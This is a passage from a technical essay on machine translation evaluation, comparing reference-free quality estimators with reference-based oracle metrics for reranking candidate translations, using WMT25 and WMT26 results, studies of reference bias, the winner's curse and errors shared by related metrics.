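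The COMET figure is far worse than the 11% that Agrawal and colleagues' correlations implied for the same pair. The WMT25 test was harder because its organisers chose difficult source texts, used longer, paragraph-like segments, and covered a wider range of languages. Some systems had also tuned their output on automatic metrics, which makes those metrics less reliable, but CometKiwi-22 remained weak when the organisers kept only systems unlikely to have done so. Its agreement with the raters' ranking of whole systems rose only from 0.526 to 0.551, while COMET-22's rose from 0.709 to 0.770.

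How much a reference helps depends on its quality. In English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, the raters placed the human reference around the middle of the systems. Compared with the language pairs that had the best references, system-level agreement with the raters was 0.14 to 0.16 lower for metrics that compare wording or word representations, only 0.04 lower for COMET-22, and more than 0.1 higher for several reference-free language models. Faults in the reference carry over to the oracle, so *a* can be low for reasons unrelated to the metric.

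The results also bear on Freitag and colleagues' point about comparing candidates. Three reference-free relatives of COMET that use extra translations as context reached 50.1% to 50.6%, about two points above CometKiwi-22. Their training data also differed, so the extra context may not explain the whole difference. Yan, Ding and Wang (2025), in *Nvidia-Nemo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission*, had the language model Qwen3 score several translations relative to each other. They report better agreement with human judgment, but only when the model first evaluated the translations and then refined its scores. In the official results, their relative scoring was no better than their separate scoring at ordering translations of the same segment. Relative scoring got 39.1% of pairs right, and separate scoring got 39.9%.

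### The 2026 results

In 2025, general-purpose language models ranked whole systems well but did poorly on individual segments. A year later they led on both. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on a family of translation models, reproduces results from the WMT26 evaluation for eight priority translation directions:

| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
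| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| XCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The segment-level figure is a Pearson correlation. It compares the differences an evaluator finds between pairs of translations with the differences the raters found.

CometKiwi-22 is still far behind COMET-22, and the ratio of their correlations implies a loss of about 30% relative to a COMET oracle. But the best estimators now beat reference-based metrics without using a reference. The WMT26 organisers seem to have drawn a similar lesson. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists their findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which doesn't mention references.

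Some of the change since 2025 may come from the switch to Pearson correlation. The 2025 measure penalised a language model for giving two translations the same round number when the raters had scored them differently, which may be why Claude 4 got only 35.2% of pairs right, less than a coin toss would. Pearson correlation penalises ties less and gives most weight to large differences, so an evaluator can do well by spotting bad translations even if it can't separate good ones.

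The references also changed. The WMT26 task description (2026) allows human translations, machine translations corrected by people, and automatically produced references. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatically produced set that covered sixteen language pairs. The references may therefore have given reference-based metrics less human knowledge than in earlier years, which would make estimators look better by comparison.

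### Length, partial errors and false confidence

An average correlation hides faults that matter when choosing among candidates for one input, such as a bias against length. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that estimators predict more errors as translations get longer, even in error-free translations, and that they favour shorter candidates for the same source. A candidate may be shorter because it omits something, so this bias can reward omissions. A reference of normal length gives a metric something to check against, and they found that adding one reduced the bias.

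Quality estimators are also less reliable in the middle of the quality range. *M2PO* (2025), which proposes a way to train translation models on ranked outputs, reports that estimator scores are unreliable for translations that are partly wrong. A competent model's pool contains many such candidates, such as a good sentence with one mistranslated verb, and most of a selector's task is ranking them.

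An estimator with these faults can still be useful for flagging translations that need correction or contain catastrophic errors. Deutsch and colleagues recommend roughly this, with other methods used to rank systems. The WMT25 results support their recommendation. In six language pairs, the organisers tested how well each evaluator could find translations that the raters had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of bad translations found with the share of flagged translations that were bad. CometKiwi-22 averaged about 44%, against 38% for COMET-22, 49% for Claude 4 and 58% for a second human rater. Only three of the more than 40 automatic evaluators did better than CometKiwi-22, although it ranked low on ordering translations of the same segment.

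The test slightly overstated the evaluators' accuracy, because the organisers chose each one's alarm threshold on the same data. Even so, it suggests that a developer could keep the model's usual output and look for an alternative only when the estimator's score falls below a threshold. The estimator would then have to detect a very bad translation, rather than rank sixteen decent ones as it must in reranking.

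### Why candidates for one input are harder to order

Most published correlations come from comparisons that are easier than choosing from a pool. The easiest is comparing whole systems, where averaging removes most of the estimator's random error. Suppose one system's translations are better than another's by 0.1 points on some scale, and the estimator's error in comparing two translations has a standard deviation of 1 point. On a single sentence, the estimator will score the better system's translation higher about 54% of the time. Averaged over 400 sentences, the error shrinks to 0.05 points, and the estimator will rank the two systems correctly about 98% of the time. This averaging doesn't help a selector, which makes a separate choice for every sentence. At WMT25, GPT-4.1 had the highest system-level agreement of any evaluator, 0.849, but ordered only 48.9% of translation pairs correctly.

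The WMT25 segment-level figures avoid this problem, and they also avoid mixing different inputs, which inflated the correlations in Landesberg's chatbot data. They are probably still too high as estimates of b. The translations came from around 20 systems of very different quality, while a selector's pool comes from one. With a limited budget, the organisers also had people rate only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently, which removed many of the close calls a selector faces.

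A narrower range of true quality can greatly reduce both correlations. In the worked example from the statistical model, a = 0.6 and b = 0.5. If those correlations came from translations by many systems, drawing all the candidates from one model might halve the spread in true quality. With the size of both scores' errors unchanged, the correlations would then fall to a = 0.35 and b = 0.28.

| Loss | Many systems | One model |
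|---|---|---|
| True quality lost relative to a perfect selector | 50% | 72% |
| True quality lost relative to the oracle | 17% | 21% |
| Oracle's gain that seems lost, on the oracle's metric | 70% | 90% |

In practice the errors would probably shrink as well, because similar candidates often contain the same misleading phrase, and an estimator's mistake about it then cancels out. Published values of b are still likely to be too high for a real pool, so the estimator is likely to be worse than it looks. But published values of a are too high for the same reason, which weakens the case against the estimator. Narrowing the range hardly changes how far the estimator falls behind the oracle in true quality, but it makes the measured gap considerably larger.

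People also find these comparisons hard. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored three candidate translations of each of 217 texts, and English translation experts revised the scores and averaged them into a gold standard. For any two candidates of the same text, an annotator's preference matched the gold standard only 54.7% of the time on average, even though the annotator's own scores had gone into it. The best annotator matched it 61.3% of the time, and Tencent's automatic evaluator, TransRubric, matched it 59.9% of the time. So when an estimator is compared with a single rater, some of its apparent error must be the rater's noise, which makes published correlations too low. This counteracts the effect of a narrow pool, and there is no good estimate of which effect is larger.

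### The reply: better estimators, but still a gap

The first defence of estimators is that their worst results are old, from COMET-QE in 2020 and 2021. QE reranking has since beaten beam search, but mostly on automatic scores, which selection can inflate, so these results are weaker evidence than human ratings would be. The evidence that estimators have improved doesn't depend on reranking, though, because WMT checks them against human raters.

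A more serious objection is that the advantage a metric gets from a reference is much smaller than the measured gap. The WMT26 correlations are 0.61 for COMET-22 and 0.426 for CometKiwi-22. If these can stand in for a and b, and the scores make independent errors, the estimator's picks would gain 30% less true quality than the oracle's, but would seem to lose 74% of the oracle's gain when scored on the oracle's metric.

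If Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose correlation is 0.736, replaced CometKiwi-22, its picks would gain 21% more true quality than the oracle's, because it follows the raters better than the metric does. The picks would still seem to lose 55% of the oracle's gain, even though they would lose no true quality relative to the oracle.

That 55% is too high if the raters were noisy, because noise makes both evaluators look less accurate than they are. Correcting for the noise cannot eliminate the loss, though. Even if rater noise accounted for all of Gemini's apparent errors and Gemini were a perfect estimator, COMET-22's correlation with true quality would be 0.61/0.736, or 0.83. A perfect estimator would then still seem to lose 17% of the oracle's gain.

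These correlations come from different systems' translations, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a pool from one model. Shared errors would also make the loss look smaller, although Gemini and COMET-22 share much less than COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 do. CometKiwi-22 loses a substantial amount of quality that a reference would have saved, so the case against it is strong. But estimator error is a weak explanation of the gap in general, because even an estimator that chose better translations than the oracle would appear to fall well short of it.

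## The case that the oracle is biased toward its one reference

The oracle measures how closely each candidate matches one person's translation. Some of that agreement reflects quality, since a candidate that mistranslates a verb won't match a reference that gets it right. The rest comes from choices the translator could have made differently. To the extent that the oracle's lead over the estimator comes from matching those choices, closing the gap wouldn't give readers better translations.

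### Why the winning score is too high

Every metric overrates some candidates and underrates others. These errors roughly cancel across a pool, but the highest-scoring candidate is usually one that the metric overrates, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose that 16 candidates are equally good and that the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 16 draws lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the average, so the oracle's pick will score about 3.5 points above average despite being no better than the rest.

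This excess raises only the oracle's side of the measured gap, because the metric that scores both picks was used to choose the oracle's pick but not the QE pick. In the example, an estimator whose errors are unrelated to the metric's would show a gap of about 3.5 points even though there is no quality to gain.

The reference is one source of these errors. In the invented pool of four translations, the oracle chose B largely because B and the reference both began "It took three attempts". The translator could just as well have written "The application was not approved until the third attempt", and then the oracle would probably have chosen A.

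Real translators also differ a good deal. Freitag and colleagues had two human translations of their English–German test set, labelled C and D. The BLEU score between C and D was about 31, while the beam search output scored about 34 against either one. The two translators therefore shared less wording with each other than the machine output shared with each of them. Learned metrics are meant to tolerate such differences.

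### Scoring the pick on a second reference

Freitag and colleagues used BLEURT as the oracle's metric on their pools of 1,000 samples. The oracle chose a sample using one of two human translations, and they then scored the sample it chose against both.

| Output | BLEURT against C | BLEURT against D |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle choosing with C | 0.827 | 0.774 |
| Oracle choosing with D | 0.779 | 0.828 |
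| Oracle choosing with both | 0.810 | 0.815 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 0.790 | 0.789 |
| The other human translation | 0.756 | 0.757 |
| Beam search | 0.716 | – |

When outputs are scored against reference C, the oracle that chose with C leads MBR decoding by 0.037, but the oracle that chose with D trails it by 0.011. Against D, the oracle that chose with D leads by 0.039, and the one that chose with C trails by 0.015. MBR decoding, which uses no human translation, therefore beats each oracle on the reference that the oracle did not use.

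When scored against reference C, the C oracle gains 0.111 over beam search and the D oracle gains 0.063. About 43% of the oracle's gain therefore disappears when outputs are chosen with one translator's reference and scored against another's.

Professional raters found an average of 0.39 MQM points of error per segment in human translation D and 1.66 in the MBR output, but BLEURT scored the MBR output higher than D when C was the reference. This is partly the winner's curse, because the MBR output was selected using BLEURT and D was not. Still, if D had been in the pool, the C oracle would probably have chosen a different candidate for most sentences.

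An oracle that selects outputs using both references scores slightly lower on each than an oracle that uses only that reference, but it beats MBR decoding on both. This isn't an independent test, because the same two references are used for selection and scoring.

Freitag and colleagues also ranked each pick among the 1,000 samples by its BLEURT score against C. The median rank was 18 for the D oracle, 8 for MBR decoding and 181 for the most probable translation. In the worst 5% of sentences, the D oracle's pick ranked 327th or lower, and MBR decoding's pick ranked 105th or lower.

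These ranks give a rough estimate of how much a candidate's score depends on the translator. Let r be the correlation, within a pool, between scores against C and scores against D. In the normal model, the D oracle gains rE standard deviations on reference C, where E is about 3.24 for 1,000 candidates. A rank of 18 in 1,000 is about 2.1 standard deviations above average, so r is about 2.1/3.24, or 0.65. About 35% of the C oracle's gain over a random pick therefore does not carry over to a second translator's reference. When the gain is measured from beam search instead, the loss is larger, at 43%, because beam search is already much better than a random pick.

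The estimate of r also puts an upper limit on a, the correlation between the metric and true quality. r equals a² if the metric's errors against the two references are unrelated, and is larger than a² if they are positively related, as seems likely for two runs of the same metric. Either way, a is at most √0.65, or about 0.81, so a perfect estimator would seem to lose at least 19% of the oracle's gain. The WMT26 correlations for COMET-22 gave a similar minimum of 17%. The two figures come from different metrics and data, so the close match is partly luck.

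MBR decoding's median rank corresponds to about 74% of the C oracle's gain, more than the D oracle's 65%. Averaging explains this well, because one translator's unusual phrasing can decide the D oracle's choice, but a single unusual phrasing has little influence when MBR decoding compares a candidate with 1,000 others.

The experiment covers one language pair and one metric, and compares the oracle with MBR decoding, not with QE reranking. MBR decoding also chose by BLEURT, so any BLEURT error that doesn't depend on the reference benefits both methods. Without human ratings of the oracle's picks, we don't know which method chose better translations.

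The same problem affects other tasks. In *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sample 256 sets of error marks for each translation. They chose one set either by MBR decoding or with an oracle that used a human annotator's marks. They then turned the chosen marks into scores and checked how often these ranked translations in the same order as the annotator's scores. The best result was 57.9% for MBR decoding and 92.6% for the oracle. They caution that the oracle's result, an upper bound, is "likely optimistic" because it relies on a single annotation and so overfits to one annotator. Agreement between people is usually much lower, as with Tencent's professional annotators.

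### Keeping the reference and changing the metric

Scoring the oracle's picks against a second reference removes errors that depend on the first translator's wording, and scoring them with a second metric removes errors peculiar to the metric that chose them. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis used a second metric for English–German, with pools of 5 to 200 translations from the language model XGLM-2.9B. Their oracle chose translations by their reference-based COMET scores, and they scored its picks with BLEURT. Both metrics used the same reference, so the oracle could still benefit from matching that reference's wording.

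They compared the oracle with a method of their own, QE-fusion, which uses CometKiwi to merge candidates:

1. CometKiwi picks the best candidate as a starting point.
2. The method finds the stretches of text where the other candidates differ from it.
3. It tries the alternatives for each stretch in turn and keeps the versions that CometKiwi scores highest.

On BLEURT, QE-fusion matched the oracle for pools of 5, 10 and 25 candidates, but this does not show that CometKiwi can judge translations as well as a metric with a reference. The oracle can only select a whole candidate, including its mistakes, while QE-fusion can combine good parts of different candidates. With a pool of five, more than half of the merged translations did not appear even among 200 samples. QE-fusion may have matched the oracle despite choosing less well, because it had more translations to choose from.

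Plain QE reranking, which unlike QE-fusion chooses whole candidates, scored below QE-fusion at every pool size. With five candidates, a random pick scored 58.4 on BLEURT, QE reranking 70.0 and QE-fusion 71.0. If the oracle also scored about 71.0, QE reranking recovered roughly 92% of the oracle's gain over a random pick.

The 92% probably overstates how well the estimator ranks good translations. XGLM-2.9B is a weak translator, and its random samples scored 11 points below its beam search output, so the estimator could gain a lot just by avoiding very bad translations, which is easier than ranking good ones. Without that caveat, a share that high would suggest that most of the measured gap comes from scoring the oracle on its own metric.

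The same paper's main results show that a metric can favour outputs selected with it, even when the selection uses no human reference. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis compared QE reranking with COMET-based MBR decoding for 28 combinations of language model and language pair, with five candidates per sentence. MBR decoding had the higher COMET score in 19 of the 28, but QE reranking had the higher BLEURT score in all 28. For English–German with Llama2-7B, MBR decoding scored 0.5 points higher on COMET and 0.7 lower on BLEURT.

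Vernikos and Popescu-Belis suspect "reward hacking", because COMET both chose and scored the MBR output. CometKiwi is related to COMET, so the COMET scores for QE reranking may be somewhat inflated too. A COMET oracle is more exposed to this problem than either method, since it maximises the score it reports.

### Faulty references, and one that was too good

Besides being only one of many possible translations, the reference is sometimes a bad one. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, had professional translators rate the Chinese–English human reference alongside 15 machine translations. The reference averaged 4.83 MQM points of error per segment. Eleven of the machine translations did better, and the best averaged 2.10. The organisers rechecked the ratings and confirmed that the reference had many errors.

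If the reference contains a mistake, the oracle can score a candidate that repeats the mistake higher than one that avoids it. A reference-free estimator doesn't have this problem because it never uses the reference. In the overall WMT23 ranking across three language pairs, CometKiwi scored 0.782 and COMET 0.779, so having a reference gave COMET no advantage that year.

Better translations do not always make better references, however. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, compared four Czech translations of the same English news texts. Two came from standard vendors, one came from a high-quality vendor, and translation scholars produced the fourth as an "optimal" reference. The table shows the Kendall rank correlation between each metric's scores and human ratings of individual translations.

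| Metric | Weakest reference | High-quality vendor | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.090 | 0.128 | 0.123 |
| BLEURT | 0.159 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| COMET-20 | 0.172 | 0.185 | 0.181 |
| COMET-22 | 0.189 | 0.191 | 0.192 |

The reference-free version of COMET-20 reached 0.171, so the weakest reference added almost nothing to it. On most of the metrics, the scholars' reference did worse than the vendor's. Zouhar and Bojar explain that the scholars often restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, which made them harder for the metrics to match with machine translations that followed the English more closely. This is reference bias, because the better translation made most of the metrics less accurate.

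COMET-22 is an encouraging exception because its accuracy hardly changed, whereas BLEURT's changed the most among the learned metrics. Freitag and colleagues' two-reference experiment used BLEURT, so it may overstate the bias of an oracle that uses COMET-22. However, the English–Czech dataset is small, and its translations came from different systems rather than one model.

### When the reference began as a candidate

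The weakest of the four Czech references was largely a corrected version of one competing system's output. WMT tells its translators to work from scratch, but the WMT23 metrics task organisers suspected that one of the two Hebrew–English references was also an edited machine translation. Such a reference gives an advantage to the system it came from, because any wording the editor left unchanged will match that system's output.

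*A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) shows how large the effect could be. Two native French speakers picked the most promising of nine machine translations for each of 6,193 English sentences from Wikipedia, then corrected it to produce the reference. For 49% of the sentences, at least one machine translation needed no correction. In those cases, one of the nine would match the reference exactly, and an oracle would rank every other translation below it, however good it was.

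The language model DeepSeek-R1 supplied the unchanged translation for 40% of all sentences. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) scored all nine systems against the finished French text using COMET and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference. The table compares their results with those of two estimators.

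| Evaluator | Uses the edited reference | DeepSeek-R1 | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TER (lower is better) | Yes | 12.4 | 26.1 |
| COMET | Yes | 0.922 | 0.898 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | No | 2.22 | 2.23 |
| CometKiwi, average rank out of nine | No | 4.27 | 4.12 |

DeepSeek-R1 is far ahead when translations are scored with the reference, but without it DeepSeek-R1 is level with the best of the other systems on MetricX-24 and fifth by average rank on CometKiwi. The average rank slightly understates its performance because it includes 165 sentences that DeepSeek-R1 refused to translate. CometKiwi also ranked DeepSeek-R1 first more often than any other system, but neither estimator gives it a lead close to the one it has with the reference.

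Marmonier and colleagues accept that TER against a single edited reference favours the candidate that the editors started from, but reply that the editors saw all nine translations at once and borrowed wording from the ones they had not selected. Borrowing would reduce the bias, but it can't have done so where the editors left DeepSeek-R1's translation unchanged, which gives it a TER of 0. Without those sentences, DeepSeek-R1's average must be about 21, which is still better than any other system's overall average, but by much less.

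Some of the lead is probably real. The editors researched technical terms carefully, and DeepSeek-R1's command of obscure terminology impressed them. They found that CometKiwi's scores were insensitive to such terms and depended too much on trivial features such as the type of hyphen. The editing software also listed the translations in order of their CometKiwi scores, which should have drawn the editors toward the ones CometKiwi scored highest. But it also showed the name of each system, so DeepSeek-R1's reputation could have influenced them.

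The estimators probably scored DeepSeek-R1 too low, and the reference probably favoured it. Both errors widen the gap. These data can't separate their effects, but a new reference translation by someone who had never seen the nine candidates could.

Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues offer some reassurance about learned metrics in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023). They replaced the usual human references with machine translations in which professional raters had found no errors. On average, COMET's correlation with human ratings of individual translations fell by only 3%, while chrF's fell by 20%. Training the metric Prism on human ratings also made it less sensitive to the change.

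However, Vamvas and colleagues always took the reference from a system they were not evaluating. Their result suggests that COMET handles the literal style of machine translation, but they did not test scoring a candidate against a corrected copy of itself.

### How much of a gap the bias can explain

In the oracle's defense, the D oracle's picks were very good by translator C's standard. Their median rank was 18 out of 1,000, compared with about 500 for a random pick. The oracle could not have done this if its reference had only led it to copy one person's style. Zouhar and Bojar's results also support the view that references carry real information. The average correlation across their metrics was 0.154 with the best single reference and 0.166 when they averaged the scores from all four. Adding references continued to help up to about seven.

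That is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the oracle altogether. But MBR decoding came closer to translator C's standard than the D oracle did, so at least some of the information in a reference is available without one.

The share of a measured gap that comes from reference bias therefore depends on the selector. Freitag and colleagues' QE reranking experiment used the same kind of samples and scored the picks with BLEURT against reference C, so its results can be compared with the oracle's. The table uses the newer of their two estimators, COMET-QE-21. Human raters scored its picks well below beam search output.

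| Output | BLEURT against C | Behind the C oracle | Behind the D oracle | Share of the gap that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks by COMET-QE-21 | 0.631 | 0.196 | 0.148 | 24% |
| Beam search | 0.716 | 0.111 | 0.063 | 43% |
| MBR decoding | 0.790 | 0.037 | −0.011 | 130% |

Changing the oracle's reference removes 0.048 from every gap, because that amount depends only on the oracle. This is about a quarter of the gap for COMET-QE-21, so reference bias does not explain most of a weak estimator's gap. For a selector as good as MBR decoding, 0.048 is more than the whole gap. As estimators improve, this bias will make up a growing share of the gap measured against a single reference.

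## The case that related metrics share mistakes and selection exploits them

A small measured gap can arise because the estimator picks well or because the estimator and the oracle's metric overrate the same translations. In the invented pool of four, the gap was 0.12 because the reference-based metric scored the QE pick, C, which mistranslates the German *erst*, at only 0.80. Suppose the metric had missed this error, as the estimator did, and scored C at 0.91. The gap would shrink to 0.01 and the recovery share would rise from 25% to 92%, but the user would still get a translation that means the opposite of the original.

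Selection makes the problem of shared mistakes worse, because an estimator tends to pick candidates whose errors it misses (the winner's curse), and a related metric will often miss the same errors.

### Where the shared mistakes come from

COMET and CometKiwi were trained on much the same human ratings. If the raters seldom met or seldom noticed a certain kind of error, both models had few training examples that penalized it. Both also start from pretrained multilingual models. If such a model encodes two drug names almost identically, the score from a metric built on it will hardly change when a translation swaps them. A reference with the right name won't help much, because the metric can barely distinguish that name from the wrong one.

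The WMT25 translation competition produced a striking example. The organisers asked for Egyptian Arabic, but as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report, systems tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic instead. That is probably why human raters gave the system Shy-hunyuan-MT an average of 3.2 out of 100, against 77.0 for GPT-4.1. The scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* point the other way:

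| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Shy-hunyuan-MT | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | No | 0.658 | 0.534 |
| XCOMET-XL | Yes | 0.388 | 0.265 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to zero is better) | Yes | −5.7 | −7.8 |
| Command A as judge | No | 76.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | No | 75.0 | 84.1 |

XCOMET and MetricX had a human reference translation that the raters placed above every system, but they still made the same mistake as CometKiwi. An experimenter who compared a CometKiwi pick with an XCOMET oracle would have seen close agreement. The two language-model judges did better, probably because their prompt named the target language. GPT-4.1 was partly judging its own output, but it also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a high score (84.5).

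Many researchers try to avoid the problem by evaluating with a different metric from the one that chose the output. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that this works only if the two metrics have nothing in common beyond their agreement with human judgment. To test how far the effect of related metrics extends, they had three estimators each choose 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, and trained a small Gemma model on each set. They then scored the models' English–Chinese translations with reference-based metrics from the same families as the three estimators.

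| Training data chosen by | COMET | XCOMET with reference | MetricX with reference (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 76.8 | 70.2 | 3.78 |
| CometKiwi | **79.3** | 74.4 | 2.86 |
| XCOMET without reference | 77.5 | **75.3** | 2.97 |
| MetricX without reference | 78.7 | 74.9 | **2.66** |

All three models trained on filtered data beat the one trained on randomly chosen data on all three reference-based metrics, so the filtering probably helped. But each metric gave its highest score to the model whose data was chosen by the estimator related to it, so which estimator filtered best depends on the metric used.

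### What people thought of the chosen translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, ran the largest test of whether translations selected by a metric are also rated highly by evaluators unrelated to that metric. They sampled 128 translations per source segment from Gemini 1.0 Pro, in 14 language pairs, and chose among them with 17 metrics, some by QE reranking and some by MBR decoding. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step.

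They then collected MQM ratings for 400 source segments in each of six language pairs: Chinese into English, and English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili. The same rater scored all the translations of a given segment, so a strict rater could not disadvantage one method. The table shows the baseline, three ways of choosing with the MetricX family, and an ensemble. MetricX-QE is the family's reference-free estimator.

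| How the output was chosen | MetricX (lower is better) | COMET-22 | Human-rated error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 85.2 | 1.52 |
| QE reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 1.77 |
| MBR decoding with MetricX | 0.66 | 84.9 | 1.59 |
| Best 32 by MetricX-QE, then MBR decoding with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.0 | 1.53 |
| Ensemble of many metrics | 1.09 | 86.4 | 1.27 |

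QE reranking with MetricX-QE cut the MetricX error score by 43% (p < 0.001), but human raters found 16% more error in the reranked output than in greedy decoding's output (p < 0.01).

Kovacs and colleagues did not run a reference oracle, but we can bound its score from their results. A MetricX oracle choosing from the same samples would have had an error score between 0, the metric's minimum, and 0.66, the score MBR decoding achieved. MetricX-QE would therefore have seemed to recover between 43% and 74% of the oracle's gain over greedy decoding, even though the raters saw no gain.

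The automatic scores cover 14 language pairs and the human ratings only six, so the columns don't describe quite the same translations. More than half of the rise in human-rated error came from English–Malayalam, where the error rate rose from 1.74 to 2.60. This is the only pair where the change is significant by itself. Most of the rest came from Chinese–English, and the error rate barely moved in the other four pairs.

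The wider pattern doesn't depend on Malayalam, though. Human raters made 24 comparisons between single-metric selectors and greedy decoding, covering eight selectors, some in only two language pairs. The selector did worse in 18 comparisons, six of them significantly, and was never significantly better. In English–German, CometKiwi-23-XXL's picks had a worse error score than greedy decoding, 2.96 against 2.22. Across the 14 language pairs, CometKiwi's picks and greedy decoding both averaged 85.2 on COMET-22, but the picks scored more than four points higher than greedy decoding on XCOMET-XXL.

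The type of error changed too:

| How the output was chosen | Accuracy errors | Fluency errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| QE reranking with MetricX-QE | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| MBR decoding with MetricX | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ensemble of many metrics | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

"Other" covers style, terminology and local conventions such as date formats. With MetricX-QE, accuracy errors rose by a third while "other" errors fell slightly. The trade-off was clearer in Chinese–English, where fluency errors fell from 0.42 to 0.24 while accuracy errors rose from 1.72 to 2.54. The paper's significance marks for this breakdown repeat those for the totals, so they don't show which individual changes are reliable.

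In one of the Chinese–English examples, a customer asks a shop whether an order has gone out, and the seller answers "not yet", but it can go in the afternoon. MBR decoding chose a translation in which the seller doesn't "have it in stock yet", both with MetricX and with XCOMET-XXL. The rater gave this invented detail a 10-point penalty. Given the human reference, MetricX still scored the translation well above the greedy output, and XCOMET-XXL scored it very slightly above. COMET-22 and CometKiwi-23-XXL scored it below the greedy output. Metrics that share a mistake therefore don't always belong to the same family, since XCOMET comes from the COMET family but erred with MetricX.

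Kovacs and colleagues suspect that MBR decoding is especially prone to this kind of error with a metric like MetricX, which compares texts without looking at the source. If the model invents the same detail in many samples, those samples raise one another's scores. Kovacs and colleagues also suggest why earlier studies, including the one by Freitag and colleagues with 1,000 samples, found that people liked MBR decoding. Older translation models produced clumsy text, so a selector could gain a lot by choosing fluent candidates. Gemini's greedy output was already fluent, and in five of the six pairs it had less error than the professional reference translations. MBR decoding could therefore add little fluency to make up for the accuracy it lost.

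The team also simulated how well a reference oracle would judge by correlating each metric's scores with human ratings of the selected translations, with and without the reference. Averaged over the six language pairs, Kendall's rank correlation was 0.14 for MetricX with the reference and 0.13 for MetricX-QE. It was 0.14 for both COMET-22, which uses the reference, and CometKiwi-22, which doesn't. The team warns that the sample is biased because a metric had already selected most of these translations. But an oracle that scores a QE pick is also scoring a translation selected by a metric, and on such translations the reference-based metrics agreed with human ratings hardly more than the reference-free ones did.

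### Mixing metrics that err differently

The ensemble is the best evidence that reference-free reranking can find better translations among the samples than greedy decoding produces. Each metric ranks the 128 samples, and the sample with the best average rank is selected. The version in the table combined learned metrics with overlap metrics such as chrF and left out XCOMET and CometKiwi, whose licences forbid commercial use. Its human-rated error was 1.27, significantly better than greedy decoding (p < 0.001). A two-stage variant also reached 1.27. It shortlisted 32 samples with MetricX-QE, joined by a second estimator for the African languages, and then used MBR decoding with several learned metrics.

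However, the ensemble also strengthens the case that related metrics share mistakes. Combining MetricX-QE with MetricX reduced the error only to 1.53, level with greedy decoding, so adding a closely related metric helped much less than adding unrelated ones. Measuring against a MetricX oracle would also have made MetricX-QE look better than the ensemble. The ensemble's picks score 1.09 on MetricX and MetricX-QE's score 0.90, so the ensemble would show the wider measured gap, even though raters found 28% less error in its translations.

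COMET-22 would have been a better evaluation metric here. Selecting with MetricX-QE lowered both the average COMET-22 score and human-rated quality, while selecting with the ensemble raised both. Evaluating with a second metric can therefore work if that metric doesn't share the selector's mistakes, but this is hard to know without human ratings.

### A closer look at the distortion

Pombal and colleagues looked at single translations instead of averages. They used MBR decoding to choose among 20 candidates per source text from the translation model Tower-v2-7B. For English–Chinese, choosing with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 and lowered chrF from 43.23 to 39.75. BLEU fell by about as much as chrF, and BLEURT fell slightly, while CometKiwi and both versions of XCOMET and MetricX improved.

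A fall in chrF is weak evidence of harm, because good paraphrases can also lower chrF. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared the effect of selecting outputs with COMET to the effect of a change made without metric-based selection, moving from the 7-billion-parameter Tower model to its 70-billion-parameter version. With the larger model, chrF and COMET moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations, compared with about 63% under COMET selection. Under COMET selection, COMET rose while chrF fell for about a third of translations, and even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost two points on average.

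The two metrics still agree on the direction of change for 63% of translations, a fairly modest drop from over 70%. That 63% includes cases where both scores fell, so it does not show that most translations improved. The distortion in the averages comes from a minority of translations, which an experimenter could look up and read.

They next selected translations with BLEURT and evaluated them with COMET, which is the usual precaution. COMET's scores were still too high for the accompanying change in chrF, though less so than when they had selected with COMET. The two metrics' scores for individual translations have a correlation of 0.75, so the metrics could share many errors. For English–Chinese, selecting with BLEURT slightly lowered the average COMET score, from 87.22 to 87.06. In the other three language pairs they tested, selecting with either metric raised the average score on the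 other.

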